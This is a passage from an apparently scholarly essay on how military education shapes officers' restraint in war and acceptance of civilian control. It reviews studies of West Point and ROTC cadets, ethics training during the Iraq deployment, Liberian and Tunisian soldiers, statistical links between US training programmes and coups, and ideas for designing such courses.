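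Bell's questions made trainees choose between protecting civilians, accomplishing the mission and keeping their own troops safe, a problem he calls the "combatant's trilemma". Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon* illustrates it with an enemy outpost next to a civilian's house. An airstrike destroys the outpost without risking any soldiers, but it may hit the house. Sending in infantry spares the house but puts the soldiers in danger. Doing nothing keeps everyone safe but leaves the outpost in place.

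First-year cadets at West Point and in ROTC gave similar answers. They leaned towards accepting the killing of a civilian to save a soldier, but not to accomplish a mission. Their answers had diverged by the final year:

| Question | West Point | ROTC | Civilian students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a civilian to accomplish the mission | More opposed | More opposed, but the shift was smaller | No significant change |
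| Killing a civilian to save a soldier | From mild agreement to disagreement | No significant change | No significant change |
| Risking their own unit to limit civilian deaths | More willing | No significant change | No significant change |

The civilian students' answers make ageing an unlikely explanation. West Point doesn't seem to have simply admitted gentler people either, because its first-years resembled ROTC's in both background and answers. Attrition is harder to rule out. Bell questioned each trainee only once, at the start or the end of training, so only his first-year figures include people who later left. But in the invented example above, leavers who differed from the others by 25 points moved the average by only 5. Attrition alone would be unlikely to turn agreement into disagreement unless a great many cadets left or the leavers held extreme views.

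It is less clear which part of West Point changed the cadets. Bell credits the intensity of its training in the law of war, but he uses that phrase to cover law, ethics and military values together. West Point cadets also live together under military discipline for four years, while ROTC cadets go back to ordinary student life after class. In *Seeking a Common Bond*, a thesis from the army's staff college, Parker adds that the two programmes design, deliver and assess character education differently. The extra law teaching doesn't appear to explain the shift by itself. West Point graduates talked more about ethics simulations, group discussions and meeting combat veterans. Adding thirty hours of law lectures to an ROTC course might therefore achieve very little.

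When schools are in different countries, differences between their societies can also affect the comparison. At West Point and at the South African Military Academy in Saldanha, cadets' values and long-term commitment to the armed forces appear to depend on military socialisation and on how far the wider society reinforces the same values. An evaluator who found better attitudes at one academy could not tell whether its teaching or its country was responsible. Commitment also affects who stays, so the cadets an academy influences most may be the ones who would have remained anyway.

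Bell also asked army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led their units. Leaders from West Point enforced the law of war more than leaders from the other two programmes, but they were no stricter about other rules. If West Point merely attracted strict people, its graduates should have enforced those other rules more strictly too. West Point leaders also seemed to emphasise ethical values and civilian protection more, but these differences were not statistically significant. Some veterans may have known where their leader trained, and this may have biased how they remembered him.

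Units whose leaders talked about protecting civilians as the right thing to do were much more likely to give it priority. This remained true after Bell controlled for enemy threat, morale, discipline and several other factors. But each veteran described both the leader and the unit, so a veteran proud of the unit may have rated both highly.

### The partisan gap among ROTC cadets

In *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions, including some close to becoming officers. When protecting civilians conflicted with the mission or the safety of their troops, Democratic-leaning cadets generally gave civilian protection more weight than Republican-leaning cadets. The gap was "partially resilient" after sustained training, which included combat ethics and the law of war. Bell and colleagues explain the gap with Moral Foundations Theory,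 which holds that people with different politics base their moral judgements on different concerns.

A course could work and still leave a gap between Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning cadets, since it could move both groups by the same amount. But while the gap remains, a change in enrolment can look like a change in the course's effect. Suppose 60 per cent of Democratic-leaning cadets and 40 per cent of Republican-leaning cadets would risk their unit to spare civilians. A class split evenly between them would score 50 per cent, and a class that was 70 per cent Republican-leaning would score 46. The course would appear to have got 4 points worse even though the teaching hadn't changed.

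Evaluators should therefore ask about party and report each party's results separately, so that they compare people with similar politics. Some colleges won't allow this, as the war colleges' conditions for the survey on disobedience showed. ROTC is also less intensive than West Point, so the gap might shrink further over four years there.

### Asking the same people twice

The most direct remedy for attrition is to question the same people before and after a course and compare each person's answers. The Swiss Military Academy in Zurich tried this with 46 officers who took a course in ethical decision-making for six hours a day over five days. They wrote essays on two moral dilemmas on the first day and on two different ones on the last, and raters working independently gave the later essays better marks. The twenty officers who took a third test six months later scored lower than at the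 end of the course but higher than at the beginning. People still drop out of studies like this, and the twenty who came back may have been the keenest.

The Swiss raters scored how well officers reasoned, which is a skill, and an officer can reason well about a norm without accepting it. But if a skill fades within six months, a college shouldn't assume that a belief formed on a staff course will last until the officer is a general who disagrees with a minister.

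To follow individuals, researchers have to link their answers, and people who think their answers can be traced may be less honest. As a compromise, each cadet can make up a code from private facts, such as the month a grandmother was born and the first letter of a childhood street. Researchers can then match the two questionnaires without a list of names, although some cadets will forget their codes. Permission is also likely to be harder to get, because researchers have to ask a college twice. Jim Golby, the former West Point instructor, told Army Times that samples like the one in the academy's norm survey are "extremely rare".

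Following the same people doesn't separate the effect of schooling from the effect of ageing, so the evaluator still needs a comparison group. That group should also answer the questions twice, because having thought about them may change people's answers the second time.

### Ethics training during a deployment

In late 2007 the American general commanding a division in central Iraq ordered battlefield-ethics training for all his soldiers, because surveys of troops in Iraq had found no improvement in how they treated civilians. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed the results in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers.

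The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Soldiers watched short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then discussed them in small groups with their own leaders. Each leader had first taken the session with a superior and worked from a script that left room for the unit's own experiences. Soldiers had said in earlier focus groups that ordinary slide briefings didn't work and that they wanted to hear from their leaders.

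In August 2007, three to four months into a 15-month deployment, 397 soldiers from the brigade completed the first survey. The training ran from 11 December to 30 January. Three to four months later, Warner and colleagues invited 500 randomly chosen soldiers from the brigade to fill in another anonymous questionnaire, and 421 did. Both surveys asked about conduct over roughly three months.

| Soldiers who said that they | Before (%) | After (%) |
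|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7 | 20.7 |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6 | 5.0 |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Saw a member of their unit mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0 | 58.9 |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person | 41.6 | 64.4 |
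| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8 | 27.3 |

Chance could explain the fall in hitting and kicking, but probably not the other changes. The differences are large for a session no longer than a film. The survey asked soldiers what they had done as well as what they believed.

Warner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and could not link individual soldiers' answers. Something other than the training may therefore have improved conduct between August and the following spring. They argue that soldiers elsewhere in the 2007 survey who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse, so they would have expected conduct to worsen without the training.

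The answers about combat weaken this reply. The questionnaire asked what soldiers had experienced during the deployment, so the share who had come under attack or ambush should have risen considerably between the surveys. It was 50 per cent in the first survey and 51 per cent seven or eight months later. The later months may have been much calmer for the brigade, and Warner and colleagues found that combat exposure was the strongest predictor of unethical conduct. Less fighting could therefore explain some of the fall in property damage and insults.

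It would not so easily explain why many more soldiers were willing to report a comrade. But they had learned from their own leaders what answer the army wanted, and the survey couldn't show whether they would actually report one. Researchers could have addressed several of these doubts by surveying a brigade outside the division at the same two times. The 2007 survey had already covered brigades across Iraq, so only the second round was missing.

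### Drawing lots

Random assignment controls for ageing, selection and outside events together, because chance decides who takes the course and the groups differ only by luck at the start. No country is likely to assign teenagers to a military academy such as West Point by lottery, but colleges can randomise smaller things, such as whether a seminar takes a new unit on civilian control this term or next. Both groups would answer the same questions before the second group started the unit.

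Commanders may object to withholding training that they think prevents abuse. Warner and colleagues considered a randomised design impossible in the middle of a war, and a three-month comparison would have left some soldiers untrained for at least that long. The objection is weaker at a college with too few instructors to teach everyone at once, because some students have to wait anyway and drawing lots is a fair way to choose them.

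Cadets also talk to one another, so a lesson given to half a company will soon reach the other half. The college should therefore assign whole companies or seminars to receive the lesson or not, although this requires more participants than assigning individuals.

Comparing trained units with untrained ones is much less useful if commanders choose who receives the training. *Dispensing with mandatory law of war training in U.S. Army is 'dangerous'*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), describes a new army regulation that leaves some previously compulsory training in the law of war to commanders' discretion. Any later comparison would also be between commanders who cared about the subject and commanders who didn't. Bell's veterans reported that units behaved very differently depending on what their leaders emphasised, so this bias could be large.

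According to the Lieber Institute's *The Efficacy of the U.S. Army's Law of War Training Program* (2020), a 2006 Defense Department directive required the services to run programmes to prevent violations of the law of war, and the 2020 version required "effective" programmes. To tell whether it meets that requirement, a service needs better evidence of what its soldiers would have done without the training.

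Researchers can also randomise what people read in a questionnaire. Bell's *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* reports experiments with Philippine and Australian forces that tested whether combatants' support for an imagined operation would change if 25, 50 or 75 per cent of their peers supported it. Such an experiment can separate the influence of peers from the effect of who joins the army. But it measures the effect of a few words on an answer given minutes later, rather than the effect of a year's teaching on an officer's career, which is what a college wants to know.

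### From restraint in war to civilian control

The studies that best separate schooling from selection concern restraint in war. None of them measured whether officers accept civilian control, so applying their results to that question requires an argument.

The argument for extending the findings on restraint to civilian control is that restraint is a demanding norm. By their final year, West Point cadets were more willing to put their own soldiers at risk to protect strangers, and the comparison with civilians makes it likely that something about the academy was responsible. A school that can teach this can probably also persuade cadets that a president may reject good advice, a belief that requires no sacrifice from a 20-year-old. Whichever norm a school teaches, years of living under it, with discussion and practice, will probably also influence cadets more than a few lectures.

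The pressures against restraint in combat differ from the pressures against obeying civilian leaders. The ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law* finds that concern for troops' safety and for military advantage pulls combatants away from restraint. A general who resists a president's decision is more likely to be moved by confidence in his own expertise, loyalty to his service or dislike of the president's party. Training that helps a lieutenant manage fear for her platoon may not help with any of these. Party loyalty affected ROTC cadets' answers even about protecting foreign civilians, and it should matter more when the question is whether to obey a politician.

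The teachers' position differs too. A colonel who tells soldiers not to kick prisoners wants them to follow the rule and can enforce it immediately. When he teaches civilian control, the rule restrains his own profession, and he may privately believe in exceptions to it, as did most of the war college students who answered the survey on disobedience. The Iraq results came from leaders who taught a rule during the deployment in which soldiers had to apply it, so those results provide little evidence about teaching a lesson that has to last for decades.

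Learning one norm well can even lead an officer to break the other. Joyce, whose Liberian experiment set human rights against civilian control, argues that American training creates such conflicts. An officer who has learned restraint well may refuse a minister's order to clear a square by force. Both norms require the refusal if the order is unlawful, but if it is lawful though harsh, refusing means that the ethics course succeeded and the course on civilian control failed. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use attitudes to restraint as a substitute for attitudes to civilian control.

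They could still use Bell's design, because it doesn't depend on what the questions are about. A researcher could ask cadets at West Point, ROTC cadets and civilian students whether an officer should promptly carry out a lawful order that he or she considers unwise, varying the president's party at random. The researcher should question the same people in their first and final years, and ask cadets who leave early to answer again when they go.

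## Training foreign officers, their attitudes and the record of coups

The American military has never attempted a coup, so counting coups at home can't show whether its schools work. But the same schools teach officers from countries where coups happen. Researchers have surveyed some of these foreign officers and soldiers about their beliefs and counted coups in their countries.

### Who attends and what they learn

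International Military Education and Training (IMET) is a United States programme that pays for foreign officers' schooling. American officials decide how many places each country gets, and the country's own government largely picks the students. *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) describes courses that range from a few weeks in the student's own country to a year in the United States. Almost every eligible country takes part. The curriculum explicitly includes human rights and civil-military relations, along with many other subjects. Amadou Sanogo, the Malian army officer who overthrew his country's elected government in March 2012, had learned English in Texas, studied intelligence work in Arizona, trained with the marines in Virginia, and taken the US Army's basic course for infantry officers in Georgia.

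IMET is only one of nearly 200 American programmes, which together trained about 76,400 foreign students from 154 countries in the 2015 fiscal year, at a cost of $876.5 million. Another, the Combating Terrorism Fellowship Program, began in 2002 and mostly takes fairly senior officers. It also accepts students from rich countries that cannot get IMET, and civilian control is not central to what it teaches.

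Since 2017, American law has required every effort to build up a foreign military to include some teaching on the law of war, human rights, the rule of law and civilian control, a requirement that is easy to meet. After Sanogo's coup, the general in charge of American forces in Africa conceded that his command had concentrated on tactical and technical training and had probably spent too little time on values and ethics. His remark implies that more teaching would have helped, an assumption researchers tested in Liberia.

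### Liberia: stronger norms that gave way

The United States rebuilt Liberia's army from scratch after a civil war that ended in 2003. In *Soldiers' Dilemma*, Joyce (2022) used a survey experiment to find out what the new soldiers had learned. The figures below come from *Mixed Messages*, a 2021 draft of that article.

Two American companies did most of the training. One, DynCorp, designed its course on the belief that after 14 years of war most Liberians knew how to fire an AK-47 but not when or at whom. The first class of 105 recruits therefore spent three weeks on the laws of war, human rights and civil-military relations. The State Department cut those three weeks after the first class to save money, although instructors kept teaching these norms alongside technical skills. Recruits joined in eight batches between 2006 and 2015. The first three received the full American training, the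 next two received part of it, and the last three received none, partly because the money had run out.

In December 2017 a local firm surveyed 270 soldiers, drawn at random from the rosters of units across the country. They made up about 15 per cent of the force and ranged from privates to colonels, so the results cover enlisted soldiers as well as officers. Some of the soldiers, chosen at random, heard a story about a protest before answering.

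Joyce's first result comes from the 144 soldiers who did not hear the story. Those with more American training expressed more support for democratic norms and were more willing to say that the military should put the security of the people above the security of the government. The differences remained after Joyce controlled for education, wealth and rank. This is evidence that the teaching worked, but not proof, because the best-trained soldiers had also served longest. Joyce points out that six of the eight batches joined within about three years, and that few soldiers had left, since the army renews their contracts automatically. This makes attrition an unlikely explanation, but the first people to volunteer for a new, American-run army may already have shared its values.

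The other soldiers heard that a tariff increase had led to a strike and street protests. The police were managing, but the president wanted to send a forceful message and ordered the military to stop the protests. The military commander refused. Soldiers then chose one of three opinions: the order was illegal and the military should stay out, the order was legal and the military should intervene, or the question didn't matter so long as soldiers obeyed their commander and stayed united.

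Soldiers who heard this story were less willing to put the people's security first, by nearly a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. They were twice as likely to choose the opinion about sticking together as the comparison group was to choose a similarly worded one about peacekeeping. Their views on military rule, one-party rule and abolishing elections did not change by more than chance could explain. Support for putting the people first fell among soldiers with American training, the group that supported this norm more strongly when no protest was mentioned.

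Joyce argues that when two norms clash, soldiers stop taking either for granted. They weigh the consequences and fall back on cohesion, the norm of keeping the unit and the army together, which also protects their own interests. American training builds teamwork and a shared military identity, so it may strengthen cohesion as well as respect for civilians. When Joyce asked two Liberian officers what they would do if human rights and civilian control came into conflict, they immediately answered "Egypt." They meant 2011, when Egypt's army declined to fire on protesters and let the president fall. Two years later, the same army overthrew his elected successor.

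The experiment tests a conflict between two norms less clearly than Joyce suggests. Liberian commanders helped write the story and regarded the president's order as plainly illegal, because the army may help the police only as a last resort and the police were coping. Civilian control does not require anyone to obey an unlawful order, so a soldier who had learned the norm properly faced no conflict. The experiment shows that the trained soldiers were unsure of this, which is also a failure of teaching, but a more ordinary one. A better test of norm conflict would use a lawful order that was likely to hurt people.

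The answer about sticking together is also hard to interpret. In the story the commander has already refused to send troops, so a soldier who sides with the commander is siding with the refusal. The same soldier might have followed a commander who agreed to send them. Only 49 soldiers in the survey had no American training, and 22 of them heard the story. If answers on the four-point scale had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the effect among those 49 would be about 0.56 points. These soldiers could easily have reacted the same way as the American-trained ones without the survey detecting it. Joyce treats the results as preliminary.

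Even so, the interviews suggest why trained soldiers might have been confused. Human rights and civilian control were taught by different American organisations, and American officers told Joyce that they tried to avoid the subject of clashes between the two. One Defense Department official said that foreign militaries asking about illegal orders got "54 different answers". Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, Joyce recommends that instructors openly rank the two principles, for example "people first, governments second", and that the United States put more effort into military courts and other institutions that can rule on whether an order is legal. The second proposal is better, because an officer can use the slogan to justify refusing any order he thinks harmful, whereas a working military court lets him find out whether the order binds him. Liberia's army still had no functioning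 justice system in 2017.

### Tunisia: learning what the hosts do

Foreign students also learn from what they see outside the classroom. Grewal (2022), in *Norm Diffusion through US Military Training in Tunisia*, compared Tunisians trained in the United States with Tunisians trained in France. Both countries teach civilian control, but they practise it differently. American officers vote in large numbers, and 70 per cent of American defence secretaries since the Second World War had once been commissioned officers, compared with 23 per cent of French defence ministers. French soldiers could not vote between 1872 and 1945 and still may not join political parties.

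Grewal surveyed 72 retired officers, almost all of them colonels or the rank above, in 2016. Thirty-nine had studied in the United States and 32 only in France. In 2018 he used Facebook advertisements to reach 253 people who said they were or had been in the Tunisian military, including 28 with American training and 19 with French. On a five-point scale of agreement, people with American training scored higher on all four questions about the military's political role:

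| Statement | Survey | How much higher American-trained people scored | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defence minister should be a retired officer | 2016 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| Soldiers and officers should have the right to vote | 2016 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| The president should be a retired officer | 2018 | 1.11 | 1.0 |
| It is appropriate for someone in the military to vote | 2018 | 1.17 | 1.1 |

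These gaps are large but imprecisely estimated, and three of the four only just exceed the margin of error. Both surveys found gaps in the same direction, which makes them somewhat more credible.

Grewal's interviews count against the alternative explanation that officers with political ambitions chose to train in America. The Tunisian military usually sent officers wherever there was a free place in their speciality, and the few who could choose mostly went by which languages they spoke. American-trained respondents also did not differ from French-trained ones on questions where the two host countries agree, such as whether democracy suits Tunisia. Officers who had wanted a bigger political role all along would probably have differed on those questions too, for instance by asking for a military adviser to parliament.

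Some of the retired officers described the influence of their time abroad. One had noticed that officers in the United States could vote for either party, and came home wanting the same for Tunisia. Another had watched France debate officers' unions and conclude that they would politicise the army, and he opposed giving officers the vote for the same reason. A group of retired officers, several of them American-trained, founded a party and ran in the 2019 parliamentary elections. Its leader said he would happily serve as defence minister, and cited the retired generals in Donald Trump's cabinet.

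None of this is disobedience. An officer can vote in private without taking sides in public, and a retired general who wins an election holds office lawfully. Tunisian officers trained in the United States might therefore score worse than French-trained ones by a French standard of civilian control, but well by an American one. Still, the result should worry a college that hosts foreign students, because they also learn from the habits of its own officers. In the dining hall, a visiting Tunisian captain could pick up the view, common among West Point cadets, that a defense secretary should have served in uniform.

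### Hungary, and what politicians do with trained officers

Fabian (2020), who had served in the Hungarian military for 24 years, tested IMET's influence in Hungary in *Improving Foreign Militaries*. He interviewed and surveyed Hungarian officers and non-commissioned officers about democratic values, human rights and military intervention in politics, and found support for the view that IMET passes these norms to the people who attend. He also matched graduates with similar colleagues who had not attended. Matching can account for differences recorded in a questionnaire, such as rank, but not for unrecorded ones. If Hungarian commanders nominated their more liberal-minded captains, the graduates would support these norms more than their colleagues even if the course had taught them nothing.

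Hungary was also in NATO and the European Union by then, so a returning officer would have heard similar lessons at home. In other countries, politicians contradict those lessons. Rulers who fear their own army often "coup-proof" it by giving the best commands to relatives and members of their own ethnic group, or by building a rival force to watch it. American advisers can persuade soldiers to accept civilian control when conditions are favourable, as they seem to have done in Liberia after 2006. They also tried in Iraq between 2003 and 2014, but a prime minister who promotes officers for personal loyalty gives ambitious officers a reason to ignore that advice. The army may then become a tool of whoever is in power, even though the course worked as intended.

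A survey of that army's officers would not reveal the problem, since they might still hold the right beliefs. The alternative is to look at what armies have done.

### Counting coups

The first statistical studies were encouraging. According to Grewal's review, Carol Atkinson found in 2006 that countries that sent officers to the United States under IMET later became more democratic on a standard scale, and in 2010 that their governments respected human rights more. Also in 2010, Tomislav Ruby and Douglas Gibler found fewer coups in countries that sent officers to American war colleges.

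Savage and Caverley reached the opposite conclusion about coups. They used data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009 and counted both successful and failed attempts in which the military took part. The Nation's *The Pentagon Has a Small Coup Problem* gives the raw numbers, which Caverley supplied. A "country-year" is one country in one year.

| Training under IMET or the counterterrorism programme | Country-years | Coup attempts the next year | Rate |
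|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 3,274 | 165 | 5.0% |
| None | 4,101 | 110 | 2.7% |

(The published article gives 5.3 per cent for country-years with IMET.)

The 165 coups and the 5 per cent rate mean little unless they are compared with the second row. *Training the Man on Horseback* (2017), Savage and Caverley's summary of their work in War on the Rocks, reports that 60 per cent of the coups took place in countries that had received training the year before, and this figure needs the same comparison. Those countries account for 44 per cent of all the country-years, so 44 per cent of the coups, or about 122 of the 275, would have followed training even if it had no effect.

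The raw gap of 2.3 points could be entirely due to which countries received training. Rich countries such as Japan and most of western Europe were not eligible for IMET, and they hardly ever have coups. Suppose, with invented rates, that half of the untrained country-years belonged to stable countries with a coup rate of 0.3 per cent, and half to fragile ones with a rate of 5 per cent. The average would be 2.65 per cent, almost exactly the rate in the table. If training went only to fragile countries and had no effect, their rate would still be 5 per cent, and the gap would be 2.35 points.

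Savage and Caverley therefore controlled for income, economic growth, democracy, civil war, terrorism, time since the last coup, how a country voted at the United Nations and several other factors, and still found an association between training and coup attempts. The predicted risk of an attempt was roughly twice as high for a country at the 75th percentile for number of officers trained as for one at the 25th. In *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, Savage says this means an increase from 1 per cent to 2 per cent a year for an average country. Over twenty years, a 1 per cent annual risk gives about an 18 per cent chance of at least one attempt, and a 2 per cent risk gives about a 33 per cent chance.

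Trained armies also carried out more successful coups, mainly because they attempted more. Of the 165 attempts after training, 72 succeeded, or 44 per cent. War on the Rocks reports that these made up almost two-thirds of all successful coups, which leaves about 38 successes in 110 attempts without training, or roughly 35 per cent. The margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about 12 points, so these figures don't show that training makes a coup attempt more likely to succeed.

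### Why a course on obedience might help plotters

Savage and Caverley think training changes what officers can do more than what they believe. A president who receives money or tanks from abroad can shift some of his own budget to a presidential guard or to buying off rivals. But he can't redirect the skill, contacts and prestige that a colonel gains from training, which stay with the military. Savage and Caverley call these human capital.

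Most coups involve few people and little fighting. They succeed when officers outside the plot decide that the plotters will win and that resisting would only split the army. Prestige helps plotters convince them. Sanogo had become popular with ordinary soldiers by teaching English, and after his coup he wore the insignia of the US Marine Corps. Plotters can also find people they trust among those they trained with. Guineans called their 2008 coup "the German coup" because some of the officers behind it had trained in Germany and could talk privately in German.

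Trained officers are also harder to punish because a government cannot quickly replace them. In Thailand, American-trained officers led a group of 52 who attempted a coup in 1981. They spent five weeks in custody, attended an apology ceremony and returned to the army.

This mechanism could explain how training improves officers' attitudes and worsens their conduct. In the simplified version of Feaver's theory, an officer disobeys when *g*, the gain, is greater than *p* × *q* × *c* + *n*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *q* the chance of punishment, *c* its cost and *n* the strength of the norm. Take a colonel for whom *g* is 10, *p* is 0.5, *q* is 0.8, *c* is 20 and *n* is 3. The right-hand side is 11, so he stays in barracks. Suppose a year at an American war college raises *n* to 4 but makes him valuable enough that *q* falls to 0.5. The right-hand side is now

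0.5 × 0.5 × 20 + 4 = 9,

and the colonel attempts a coup although he believes in civilian control more than he did before. The numbers are invented, but they show why an evaluator can't predict conduct from a survey of attitudes alone.

Savage and Caverley also doubt that the attitudes improve much. They think officers best learn the lesson they already like, that the military is a profession with its own identity, separate from the government. A study at the National Defense University found that foreign students left with a lower opinion of the state of human rights in their own countries. This opinion may be accurate, but it may also give an officer a reason to remove his president.

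### Objections to the coup finding

Donors choose whom to train, and may choose countries where a coup is already likely. Savage and Caverley reply that American policy should have the opposite effect. A recent coup is the best predictor of another, and the law requires the United States to cut off IMET when a military overthrows an elected government, so countries should often receive no training when the risk of a coup is highest. They also found that other American military aid had no significant link with coups, and that training had no link with coups by civilians. If American officials had simply favored unstable countries, other military aid should have been linked with coups too. This is their best evidence, but it doesn't account for information that American officials had and the data left out, such as reports that a friendly president's officers were growing restless and that a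 few places at a war college might please them.

Results also depend on which programmes a researcher counts. Ruby and Gibler looked only at students in the two most senior levels of schooling. According to Savage and Caverley, most of these students' own governments paid their fees. Governments that can pay for places at an American war college tend to be richer and safer from coups. Savage and Caverley included more junior officers, but counted only training that the United States paid for.

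A newer dataset, IMTAD-USA, records American training across many more programmes. Grewal reports that when Theodore McLauchlin, Lee Seymour and Simon Pierre Boulanger Martel used it to repeat the analysis, the link with coups held for IMET and the counterterrorism programme but disappeared for American training as a whole. This result fits poorly with the human-capital theory, because Savage and Caverley had expected a stronger link in programmes that paid less attention to liberal values, since those programmes teach the skills without teaching obedience to civilians. The theory could still hold if prestige matters more than skill, since a year at an American college would impress an officer's peers more than a two-week course in radio maintenance. IMET may also go to unusually coup-prone countries for reasons nobody has measured.

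A list of trained coup leaders does not prove that training causes coups. American programmes have taught people from nearly every country, and IMET prefers students with leadership potential, so many coup leaders would be graduates even if the courses had no effect. The table does not show that the plotters had trained in America, only that somebody from their country had done so the year before. The Nation overlooks this when it attributes 72 successful coups to "American trainees".

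A coup attempt is an imperfect measure of whether officers accept civilian control. Lamin Sanneh, a Gambian lieutenant colonel with a master's degree from the National Defense University, helped to organise an attempt in 2014 against Yahya Jammeh. Jammeh had himself taken power in a coup twenty years earlier, so Sanneh was not trying to overthrow a lawful civilian authority. Results for democracies alone are more relevant to the norm of civilian control, and Savage and Caverley found that training was still associated with more coups in democracies, though the effect was smaller. Counting coups also misses more common ways of resisting civilians, such as hiding money from a finance ministry or ignoring a minister's order.

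A country's own military academy raises similar questions. It teaches cadets to obey the government, but it also houses future commanders together for several years, and they learn whom they can trust with a secret. Because governments don't found academies at random, a comparison of coup rates in countries with and without them would have to account for the size of the army, the country's wealth and the fears of whoever was in power when the academy opened.

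### A better test

Following individual officers would avoid many of these problems, but as of 2016 IMET had no system for tracking who had attended, according to a Council on Foreign Relations report cited by The Nation. A register of graduates would be inexpensive and would let researchers check whether officers who joined a coup were more likely to have studied abroad than colleagues of the same rank who stayed out of it.

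Researchers could also use Tunisia's system for sending officers abroad to deal with selection bias. A retired general told Grewal that the officers with the best records at the country's war college, usually seven a year, could repeat the course abroad. The seventh and eighth officers are probably very similar, but only the seventh usually goes. A researcher who compared the last two to qualify each year with the first two to miss out would have 20 officers in each group after ten years. If their answers on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 0.6 points, just small enough to detect differences as large as the ones Grewal found.

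## Designing a course and deciding whether civilians should attend

College staff have to plan next term's course without waiting ten years for such a comparison. They must decide when to teach civilian control, who should teach it, what students should practise, who should attend alongside them and how to mark them, using evidence that is mostly indirect.

### When to teach the norm

Cadets at the US Air Force Academy swear to support and defend the Constitution on their first day. A few years ago, thirteen cadets in an optional course on civil-military relations realised that nobody had explained the oath to them. According to War on the Rocks' *Renewing Democracy Through Oath Education at the Air Force Academy*, they were months from becoming officers but could say only that the oath required them to obey lawful orders. With their instructor, Marybeth Ulrich, they designed a lesson on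 the oath for basic training. Cadets later asked to move the lesson to the start of the summer so that the people running the training could refer back to it.

A lesson in the first week requires few resources, but an officer may not have to advise a politician for another 25 years. The effects of the Swiss ethics course partly faded within six months, while the training in Iraq, which seemed to help, took place when soldiers were dealing with civilians. Both results support teaching the norm again shortly before officers need it.

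A sensible plan would be to explain the oath before cadets take it, work through difficult cases at staff college, and give officers a day's refresher before any job that involves advising politicians. The American armed forces could also teach the subject in PME 1.5, a new distance course that officers will have to complete between staff college and a resident war college, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. The course's subjects include contested logistics and algorithmic warfare. Two hours on giving unwelcome advice would fit easily and also reach officers who never get a place at a war college.

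### Who should teach it

Officers listen to other officers. The soldiers in Iraq had asked to hear from their own leaders, and at the Air Force Academy the older cadets who supervise new ones lead the session on the oath. But a colonel who teaches civilian control may privately believe in exceptions to it. A former civilian official from the Pentagon knows less about fighting, but can explain why politicians ask for options before settling on a goal.

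Civilian academics are a third possibility. In the 1970s Admiral Stansfield Turner, who complained that war college graduates rarely found the course demanding, replaced the Naval War College's curriculum and hired civilian professors. War on the Rocks' *Finally Getting Serious About Professional Military Education* (2020) credits him with a measurable improvement in learning. Rubel (2026), a professor emeritus at the college, agrees that it gained a reputation for academic excellence, but thinks it lost something when students stopped doing original research on war. Both assessments concern how well officers learned strategy, not whether they defer to civilians.

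An officer and a former civilian official could teach each case together and disagree in front of the class. That needs two instructors per seminar, but students would see a civilian questioning a military judgement and an officer answering without taking offence.

### Lectures and collisions

All second-year cadets at the Air Force Academy take an American government course with five lessons on the Constitution and civilian control. They read George Washington's Newburgh Address and extracts from Huntington, then write a paper applying the principles to a real dispute. Possible subjects include military advice on the withdrawal from Afghanistan, partisan behaviour by retired generals, and the rule that a retired general must wait seven years before becoming defense secretary.

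The paper is probably more useful than the lessons, because an officer can agree with every sentence of a lecture without noticing that two of them conflict. For example, a lecturer might say that officers owe Congress candid answers and that they must not campaign against the president's decisions. In a case where these rules conflict, the president has decided to cut 20,000 soldiers after a general argued privately against it, and a senator asks the general in a public hearing whether she agrees. One student plays the general and another plays the senator.

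It is defensible for the officer to answer, "I recommended a larger force, the president decided otherwise, and we are carrying out his decision," but not to give the senator's staff the question beforehand. The instructor can then change one fact, such as the president's party, and ask students who change their answers to explain why. This would make students notice if they apply the norm differently depending on party, as some West Point cadets did.

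The evidence for teaching with cases is only suggestive. It comes from West Point graduates' accounts of their training and from the confusion among trained soldiers in Liberia, and neither study compared cases with lectures. The Air Force Academy project doesn't provide that comparison either. Its leaders believe that cadets now understand the oath better, but they report no test results and no comparison with cadets who didn't take part.

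Studying cases might also make officers overconfident. James Joyner and Butch Bracknell doubted that even the most educated officers could judge whether a president's order was constitutional. Ulrich and her colleagues at the Air Force Academy replied that enough education would give officers the tools to think about it. To guard against overconfidence, the discussion of each case should end with students asking who has the authority to settle the dispute and how an officer can reach them in time. Otherwise students may leave believing that the best legal argument in the seminar decides the matter.

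Wargames offer more practice, but their scoring can reward students for undermining civilian control. If the instructor scores only the battle, a team may improve its chance of winning by hiding a cheaper option from the student who plays the minister. In a better game, the minister could change the aim halfway through, perhaps from defeating an enemy to securing a ceasefire, and the instructor would score the team on how well it served the new aim.

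### The argument for mixed classes

A joint military-civilian course, in which officers study alongside civilian officials or students, rests on what psychologists call the contact hypothesis. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the members have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of people in authority. A defence college can meet all four conditions if a colonel and a diplomat write a plan together and the commandant treats both as full students, but not if the officers do the planning while the diplomat takes notes.

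Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp reviewed more than 500 studies in 2006 and found that contact usually goes with less prejudice, and that Allport's conditions help but aren't essential. Many of those studies could not rule out that tolerant people seek more contact. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck and colleagues found only 27 studies that randomly assigned people to contact and measured the outcome later. Contact generally reduced prejudice in those too, although its effect on racial and ethnic prejudice was weaker.

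To get from this research to civilian control takes several more steps:

1. Officers and civilians study together under the right conditions.
2. The officers come to like and understand their classmates.
3. They extend that respect to civilians they haven't met.
4. The respect makes them readier to accept a civilian's decision.

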